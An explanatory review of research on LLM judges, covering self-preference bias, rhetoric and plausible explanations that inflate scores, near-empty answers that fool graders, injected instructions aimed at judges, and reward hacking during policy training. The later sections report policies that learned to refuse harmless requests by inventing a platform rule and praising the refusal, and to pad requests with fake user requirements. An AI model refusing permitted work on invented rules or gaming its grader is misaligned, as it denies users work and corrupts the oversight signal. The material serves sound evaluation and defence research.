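Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders to allow for position bias.

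The bias score is how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline from equal pairs that two other models wrote. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. Related models could differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226, while an earlier DeepSeek-V3 scored only +0.024.

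In Yang and colleagues' formula, subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences for style or length, although they say it does. The baseline counts every pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so a judge that prefers the same answer in both orders always scores one success out of two. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Subtracting it corrects only for inconsistency between the two orders, so a judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. Llama-3.2-3B's bias is −0.001 only because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

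"Equal" is also imprecise. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the permitted gap. Human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

### Recognition or familiarity

Judges in these experiments aren't usually told who wrote an answer, so any real self-preference must come from something in the text. One possible cause is that a judge recognises its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could often identify their own summaries, and that the better a model did this, the more it favoured them. They used fine-tuning to vary how well models recognised their own text, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of ready-made models. But fine-tuning can also change which text a model prefers, apart from its ability to recognise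 its own.

The self-preference on those summaries is also in doubt. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment on one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 47.2% chance of winning, compared with 70.0% for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-3.5 also favoured other models' inferior summaries, and both models did the same on the other dataset. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these results depend on its judgement. If they hold, there is no self-preference in this task for self-recognition to explain.

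The other possible explanation is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues compared the perplexity of two answers with the judge's choice between them. Four of the six judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity, those four chose their own answers and other models' answers about equally often. This suggests that a judge favours its own answers because they are predictable, and would favour equally predictable answers from any source.

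That is still a correlation. Predictable answers may be clearer or more conventional, and the judge may be responding to those qualities instead. The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because OpenAI doesn't provide the necessary probabilities. Rewording an answer to raise its perplexity without changing its meaning would be a more direct test, but it would also make it harder for the judge to recognise the answer as its own. To decide between the two explanations, an experiment would have to change either perplexity or recognisability while holding the other fixed.

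In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed wording as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, thirty times. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections were distinctive enough that simple software could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Self-preference should therefore have appeared here if familiar content were enough to cause it.

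Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and other models' selections 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference across judges was 0.181 points. It fell to 0.003 when two judges that gave almost everything the same scores were excluded. Chae and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters little in this task. Their result doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity with wording, which perplexity mainly measures, and judges varied enough that some may still have favoured their own selections.

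### The effect of naming the author

Labels had a much clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own, while its real author made a difference of only 0.02. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

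The models also showed a smaller effect when judging research proposals, of 0.196 points on a 10-point scale for overall quality. Proposals with the "own" label scored higher for novelty but lower for feasibility, so the label doesn't simply raise every score. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving authorship out of the prompt. That is harder when a model revises its own work, because the earlier draft is often in the same conversation.

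### Whether reasoning reduces self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons first is less likely to choose its own wrong answer over a correct one. The table shows how often judges made this error on MATH500, in percent. The last column is for related models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 to reason at length.

| Base model | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
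|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |

Reasoning helped every judge, though less on factual questions, where the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 48.1% to 41.2% with short reasoning. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, because the long-reasoning models judged a different set of answers, which they had written themselves. Some averages are also based on very few questions.

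These figures count wrong verdicts in the judge's favour, so they fall whenever a judge gets better at maths, even if its self-preference stays the same. Using the substitution test, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning. On MATH500, the remaining bias for Qwen2.5-7B was 9.4 points without reasoning and 18.9 with it, compared with −2.8 and 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B, and −4.7 and −7.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two conditions covered different numbers of questions, so the exact changes are uncertain.

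One possible explanation for the Qwen results is that a judge that works out the answer itself may repeat its original mistake. It would then favour its own wrong answer over another model's because only its own matches its working, even if it has no bias towards answers it wrote. On the discounted shirt, a judge that calculates £48 again will approve its earlier £48 but may reject another model's £32.

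Changing what the judge reasons about may help more. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, then took the majority verdict. They report that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat's bias at about +0.21, down from +0.307.

### When the judge and the policy are related

None of these experiments trained a policy, so we can only infer how self-preference affects training. The simplest form, a constant bonus, would do no harm under GRPO. If a judge adds half a point to every answer from its own model, and the whole group comes from that model, subtracting the group mean removes the extra half-point.

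A preference that varies between answers in the same group does affect training. If a judge slightly favours whichever answer sounds most like its own writing, GRPO can magnify that preference, as it did with bulleted lists, and push the policy toward the judge's style. If the judge and the policy share a base model, the policy already writes much like the judge, so the main effect may be less variety in its answers.

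Mistakes that the judge shares with the model it grades are probably a greater danger than self-preference, especially when a model such as DeepSeek-V4 grades its own work. Self-preference can also weaken training that compares the policy's answers with fixed anchors from another model, because the judge may start to prefer the policy's answers to every anchor before they are actually better.

Self-preference remains a problem when the judge and the policy have different base models but the judge wrote the policy's training data. A policy that has learned to imitate the judge's answers will produce text that is predictable to the judge. If the same judge then measures the policy's progress, some of the improvement may come from the policy's answers becoming more like the judge's. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of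 the systems under test. It also warns that overlap in the models' original training data may preserve some of the bias.

### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to combine several judges from different model families. Suppose two answers are equally good, and one judge on a panel of three wrote one of them and always chooses it. If the other two judges choose at random, the favoured answer loses only when both vote against it, so it wins 75% of the time. A fair panel would choose it 50% of the time and the biased judge alone would choose it every time, so the panel halves the bias. But if a second judge belongs to the same family and shares the preference, the favoured answer always wins and the panel doesn't reduce the bias.

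The evidence for panels is encouraging but limited. Koyama and colleagues selected the judges for a panel and fitted a weight to each. They report less bias toward particular models with no loss of performance. Xu and colleagues added smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text, and took a majority vote. The vote and a separate remedy, telling the judge to ignore where a résumé came from, reduced the judge's preference for its own résumés over human-written ones by 17% to 63%. They present both as ways to counteract self-recognition, but a panel would dilute a preference for familiar text just as well.

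When training a policy, a developer can also exclude any judge that comes from the same model family as the policy or generated its training data. This removes the most obvious source of self-preference, but the remaining judges may still share errors, as in the study where nine judges gave about as much information as two independent votes.

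## Answers written to win a judge's approval

Position bias, length bias and self-preference affect verdicts even when nobody tries to exploit them. A person writing for a judge, or a policy in training, can also add material to an answer that raises its score without improving it. Researchers have measured the effects of rhetoric aimed at the judge, plausible explanations for wrong answers, and nearly empty answers. An answer can also contain text disguised as instructions to the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review, reports success rates of 79% and 88% for this attack against two older commercial models. The basic defence is to have the judge treat everything in an answer as material to assess.

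On the question about the discounted shirt, an answer that uses rhetoric would give the wrong figure of £48 and compliment the judge. One that uses a plausible explanation would show tidy working that leads to £48. A near-empty answer would announce a solution but give no figure.

The usual measure of the damage is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong or empty answers that a judge accepts as correct. A judge that rejects every answer has a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate means little unless it is reported with the share of correct answers the judge rejects.

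### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether rhetoric raises the scores that judges give to wrong solutions to maths problems. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and checked the solutions by hand. Fourteen judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven rhetorical appeals. The table covers four of the judges on the six benchmarks, giving 24 tests of each appeal.

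| Appeal | What the added text does | Tests in which the score rose | Average rise in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to reward the writer's effort | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.6% |
| Identity | Suggests that a judge who values logic will agree | 20 | 2.3% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% |
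| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% |

The largest rise was 8.0%, when an appeal to consistency raised the average mark GPT-3.5 gave to wrong solutions on a set of contest problems from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Some partial credit may be fair for a solution with one error, but the judge's leniency without the appeal looks like a bigger problem than the appeal's effect.

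The averages also leave out every test in which an appeal failed. The appeals raised the scores GPT-4o gave in only 14 of its 42 tests, and across all 42 they lowered its scores by about 0.7%. Claiming majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks. However, anyone optimising an answer can keep the appeals that work and drop the rest. Reciprocity, for example, raised GPT-4o's scores on five of the six benchmarks. The effects of appeals can also add up. On one benchmark, combining two appeals raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average mark by 10.6%.

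Some of the smaller changes may have little to do with persuasion. Hwang and colleagues compared each altered solution with the original, not with a version containing a neutral extra sentence, so adding any text at all could have caused a change of 1%.

Persuasive language also affected the same Qwen judge's decisions when it compared two solutions. Solutions from one set won 36% of their comparisons unaltered and 42% after the researchers added an appeal to consistency. The other set's share of wins barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins.

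Larger models were not reliably better at resisting the appeals, which worked more often on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion-parameter version, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. A warning in the prompt to ignore persuasion made the Qwen judge somewhat more resistant to appeals based on consistency and pity, but not to those based on identity or reciprocity. Hwang and colleagues did not try training a judge to disregard such appeals.

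### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

A judge often needs to read an explanation, so it can't safely ignore one as it could a compliment. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that read images as well as text. The judges saw a medical image, a chart or a photograph, a question about it, and a proposed answer, with no correct answer to compare it to. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 correct. Each answer came alone or with one of several kinds of supporting text. The table gives averages for 14 judges, in percent.

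| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6 | 76.7 |
| A plain explanation | 70.3 | 87.4 |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 71.4 | 88.3 |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1 | 87.4 |

Persuasive arguments misled judges no more than plain explanations did. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and had three language models rate how rhetorical the resulting text was. The ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. The reduction was 15.2 percentage points for the most rhetorical technique and 14.4 for the least rhetorical.

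This is consistent with the maths results because the two studies start from different baselines. Hwang and colleagues added rhetoric to solutions that already showed their working, and marks changed by a few percent. Cai and colleagues started from bare answers, and most of the change came from adding any relevant explanation. Both results suggest that rhetoric adds little once a judge has read a coherent case for the answer.

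An explanation could mislead a judge by making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, or by making the judge more willing to accept both. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these effects. If a judge rejects a share $R_w$ of wrong answers and a share $R_c$ of correct ones, then:

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(R_w) + z(R_c)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts answers more readily. The averages in the table give a $d'$ of 0.54 and a $c$ of −0.46 with no explanation, and 0.61 and −0.84 with a plain explanation. Cai and colleagues calculated the figures for each judge separately and also found a clear shift toward acceptance and no clear change in $d'$.

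Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a shift like this. The judges' average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because they accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

In policy training, the effect of explanations depends on which answers have them. If all do, GRPO partly cancels the general rise in approval by subtracting the group mean. If only some do, being correct gives an answer much less of an advantage. The judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers with no explanation and 70.3% of wrong answers with a plain explanation, a gap of 6.4 points instead of 19.1.

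Only explanations that fit the answer made judges more lenient. Generic text made them very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Even when a judge had labelled an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a relevant explanation led it to accept the answer 36–39% of the time, compared with 10% for generic text.

Explanations still led some recent judges to accept more wrong answers. GPT-5.4 accepted 64.6% of wrong answers without an explanation and 72.9% with a plain one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers when given an explanation, although explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs. The effect was largest for the eight open models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points.

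Text-only judges show a similar split. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess a small Qwen model's answers to 500 factual questions, with and without the reasoning that led to them. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table converts their results into shares of the wrong answers and of the correct ones, in percent:

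| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 → 85.7 | 15.5 → 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 30.5 → 28.6 | 11.2 → 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 → 23.4 | 8.6 → 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6 → 7.6 | 9.5 → 44.0 |

Tu and colleagues conclude, with examples, that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors, but the figures suggest that these judges mainly became stricter. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% largely because most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers raised accuracy. By the formula above, its $d'$ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger writer, produced the answers and reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

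The same problem affects judges that assess whether an agent completed a task. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two web-browsing agents had nearly the same true success rate, but one wrote confident, misleading reasoning. GPT-4o overestimated that agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and another judge overestimated it by 19.6.

Prompts offer only partial protection. In tests by Cai and colleagues, telling judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers with persuasive explanations by an average of 25% in relative terms, and having them answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of one point for another. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving out the explanation if a program or a judge can check the final answer alone, but not if the explanation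 also needs judging.

### Near-empty answers

A judge can be fooled even when it already has the correct answer and only has to compare a response with it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports finding this after a training run collapsed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was judging a smaller policy's answers against known correct ones, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94.3% of the policy's answers consisted of one stock phrase that announces a solution without giving it, and the judge accepted about 90% of all the answers.

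The researchers then tested other judges with ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and several stock phrases. They used five question sets, three in maths and two in general reasoning. The table shows each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any single answer on any single set, in percent.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
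| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The highest rate matters more than the average in policy training, because a policy that finds one answer the judge accepts can keep repeating it. By their highest rates, none of these judges is safe. These judges and the ones Hwang and colleagues tested are all old now, so neither set of figures describes the strongest models of late 2026. The results are more relevant to developers who still use small or older open models as judges to save money.

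The prompt asked for a yes or a no with no explanation, so these were mostly answer-only judges, though o1 reasons before it replies. Zhao and colleagues also had four of the judges reason step by step five times and take a majority vote:

| Judge | Immediate verdict | Reasoning and five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 50.9 |
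| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 40.4 |

Three judges accepted fewer empty answers on average, but the fourth accepted more than three times as many. The effect also varied by subject. On one set of general questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, while on grade-school maths it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

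Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution, instead of the submitted one, with the correct answer. On the shirt question, it would calculate £50, match that to the reference and write "yes", although the submitted answer contains no figure. If so, hiding the question should help. With the question hidden, the large Qwen judge's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general sets, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

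The same mechanism could explain why reasoning hurt the smaller Qwen judge. With reasoning, it accepted 87.6% of near-empty answers on grade-school maths, 51.6% on high-school competition problems and 4.2% on the hardest contest problems. The rate would be expected to fall this way if the judge made the mistake mainly on problems it could solve.

### Hardening a judge with negative examples

Zhao and colleagues repaired the weakness by training judges on answers they should reject. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 training examples, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong because a solution's first sentence usually restates the task without solving it. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the original and new examples together. None of the ten test answers appeared in the new examples.

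The 7-billion-parameter judge had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%. An earlier judge with the same base model, trained only on the original 160,000 examples, had an average of 1.1% and a highest rate of 11.5%. The untrained model's average was 12.6%, so ordinary training as a judge seems to have removed most of the weakness, and adding truncated answers to the training data seems to have removed most of what was left.

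The repair caused almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The judge's score fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on a benchmark of reference-based judging, but rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version. Its agreement with human verdicts fell from 0.91 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, notes that Zhao and colleagues tested the repair only on fixed answers and never trained a policy against the hardened judge. It also describes a study that did test hardening during training. The researchers searched for short texts that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused. But hardening did not remove the underlying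 weakness, since a new search found other texts that the hardened judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time. The study also covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

Negative examples should work best against answers that are easy to recognise as bad. A judge can learn to reject answers that have no content, whatever the question. But to reject a false explanation, it has to find the error, and examples of other errors may not help.

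### Whether a rationale protects the judge

The best evidence that reasoning protects a judge comes from Jayarao and colleagues, who added misleading remarks about the answers to the prompt of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, 86.6% of the judge's verdicts stayed the same with reasoning off and 91.8% with it on. When the prompt included irrelevant praise of an assistant's character, the figures were 89.2% and 93.8%. Naming a well-known model or a human expert as the author had less effect overall, but on difficult chat questions, reasoning made the judge slightly less stable, with 83.7% of verdicts unchanged instead of 85.7%. These remarks were separate from the answers, so the judge could assess an answer without relying on them.

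Reasoning was less useful when the misleading text was part of the answer. Hwang and colleagues found that asking their Qwen judge to reason tended to make rhetoric more effective, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its rationale and used it to justify a higher mark. They tested this with only one judge and one benchmark. Cai and colleagues also had judges reason before giving a verdict, and wrong answers still got higher ratings when they came with explanations.

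These results fit the view that a judge is safer relying on its own solution than on the answer's claims. But the judge still has to compare its solution with the answer, and it apparently skips this step when the answer is nearly empty. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying the content of the rationale.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that reasoning generally makes a judge resistant to manipulation. It also doesn't rule out that judges trained to reason well could be resistant, because most of these tests used ordinary models with a prompt. An exception is General-Verifier, a specialised judge whose prompt asks it to reason step by step. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, it accepted 9.7% of near-empty answers on average, but it accepted one stock phrase on 87.0% of the hardest contest problems.

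## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

In most tests of manipulation, researchers choose a trick, add it to an answer and measure how the judge responds. During policy training, tricks can emerge without anyone choosing them, because training makes any behavior that raises the reward more common. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark and still train a bad policy.

### The experiment that revealed reward hacking

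Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to grade a policy's answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller scalar models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small model and scored its answers with both the small model and the gold model.

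Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the small model's score kept rising. After the peak, the policy's additional reward came from the small model's errors rather than from better answers. A training score that rises while a gold score falls is still the standard sign of reward hacking.

In one version of the experiment, the policy wrote $n$ answers and the reward model picked the best. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original policy's with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Here it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score follows a simple curve:

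$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of 2.43 and a gold score of 1.25, almost exactly the peak. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a $d$ of 3.16, and the score drops to 1.16. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be optimized further before its answers got worse. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

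If the reward model's errors were only random noise, more optimisation would still improve the policy, though by less than its reward suggests. When a reward is the true quality plus equally variable noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers become less familiar. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Gao and colleagues expected errors like this to explain most of the decline. They also described a worse case, in which the policy manipulates the reward model. They thought their 2022 models were too weak for that, and warned that their formulas might fail once models became capable of it.

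How far a policy can safely go also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the policy's gain in quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data, $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in quality. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the highest possible gain. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 12.2, but raises the highest possible gain by only 27%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form fitted the results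 closely.

The limit holds however the developer trains the reward model, but it assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A judge that can work out the price of the shirt for itself has another source, so there is reason to hope that reasoning judges can withstand more optimisation. However, Aouad and colleagues tested only scalar models.

### Why accuracy on fixed answers may not carry over

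Two hypothetical judges are each right on 90% of benchmark pairs. One makes its errors at random. The other errs only when exactly one of the two answers contains an invented quotation, which happens in one benchmark pair in ten, and it always prefers that answer.

Training against the judge with the blind spot makes invented quotations more common. When half of the policy's answers contain one, half of all pairs have an invented quotation on only one side, and the judge's accuracy across all pairs falls to 50%. When every answer contains one, no pair triggers the blind spot, so the judge's accuracy rises to 100% even though every answer has the fault. The judge with random errors stays at 90% throughout. Testing a judge on fresh answers from the policy is therefore better than relying on the benchmark, but it has to happen before the policy settles on one kind of answer.

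*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* makes a related point with algebra. Suppose a policy trains with DPO, and $\Delta$ measures how much more it favours the better answer in a pair than its frozen copy does. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it doesn't. The gradients of these two losses always differ by:

$$\beta \, \nabla \Delta$$

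The size and direction of the change a wrong label makes to the update depend on the pair of responses. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push the policy in quite different directions. They can also produce different training data if the software discards pairs on which a judge contradicts itself.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide in practice to how much a reward model will improve a policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted the improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) itself describes a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and as a more reliable guide to how well a model picks the best of several finished answers. It advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring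 model instead of using the model itself. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch between benchmark scores and policy quality the "proxy gap" and reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do.

Two judges in *R-Align* scored within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks but produced very different policies. One was an off-the-shelf Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the other was the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. *R-Align* used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with the Qwen judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other policy's average score collapsed.

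The paper attributes the collapse to unsound rationales behind correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of the larger judge's correct verdicts came with an unsound rationale, compared with 40.0% for the Qwen model. The two judges differ in many other ways, so a better test is to train one base model with two different rewards. A 14-billion-parameter judge rewarded for both its verdict and its rationale scored 76.3% on HelpSteer3, compared with 75.5% for one rewarded for its verdict alone. Its share of unsound rationales was much lower, at 29.2% compared with 46.9%. *R-Align* reports that judges rewarded for both also produced better policies. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and decided which of the judges' rationales matched them, so the measure of unsoundness partly reflects how much a rationale differed from Gemini's.

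### Reasoning judges and a policy that learned to refuse

In the Meta and Yale study, Liu and colleagues repeated the design of the OpenAI experiment with judges that generate text. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it gives a score. They used its scores to train answer-only Qwen judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and reasoning judges with up to 8 billion. They then used these judges to train policies from three starting models, running GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts held out from training.

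Answer-only judges of every size led to severe reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Gao and colleagues had also found that such a penalty did little more than stop the optimisation early.

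With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again earned almost the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but their gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. With the smallest reasoning judge, the policies' gold scores also fell in the end, though less than with an answer-only judge of the same size.

The scores make reasoning look more successful than it was. When the researchers read the answers of a Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that the policy had learned to refuse harmless requests. Asked for an essay on the habits that lead to success, it claimed that a platform rule forbade writing essays. It then invented the text of that rule and praised its own refusal as correct. The 100 answers they inspected consistently followed this pattern. The gold judge accepted the invented rule as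 real and gave the refusal a 9. Its prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and several further changes to the prompt did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. The chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2 has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, which include software and maths problems. The table gives percentage win rates against a baseline model's answers, judged by GPT-4.1 and statistically corrected for style.

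| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy trained by the 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy trained by the 4B pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

By these figures, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write ranks above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing. The policy trained by the pairwise judge did even better without the style correction, winning 99.2% of the creative comparisons and 97.2% of the hard ones. It had learned a different trick, supplementing the user's request with requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's, which put the rival answer at a disadvantage.

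The policies that started from Llama reached such high scores, but those that started from the two Qwen models did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the starting models, so how well a trick works may depend on what the policy tended to write before training.

### Distillation, rubrics and reasoning effort

The researchers varied the judges to find out what made the gold scores rise. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect, and how the gold scores of the policies trained with it changed.

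| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| Answer-only, 14B, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | Showed the worst hacking of the distilled 8B judges |
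| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict how well a judge trained a policy. The judge with the highest agreement was an answer-only judge, and the policies still hacked it. It used rubrics, lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but they helped the trained answer-only judge only a little and made no real difference to the hacking. A reasoning judge less than a third of that judge's size, with agreement almost four points lower, trained policies that the gold judge rated highly.

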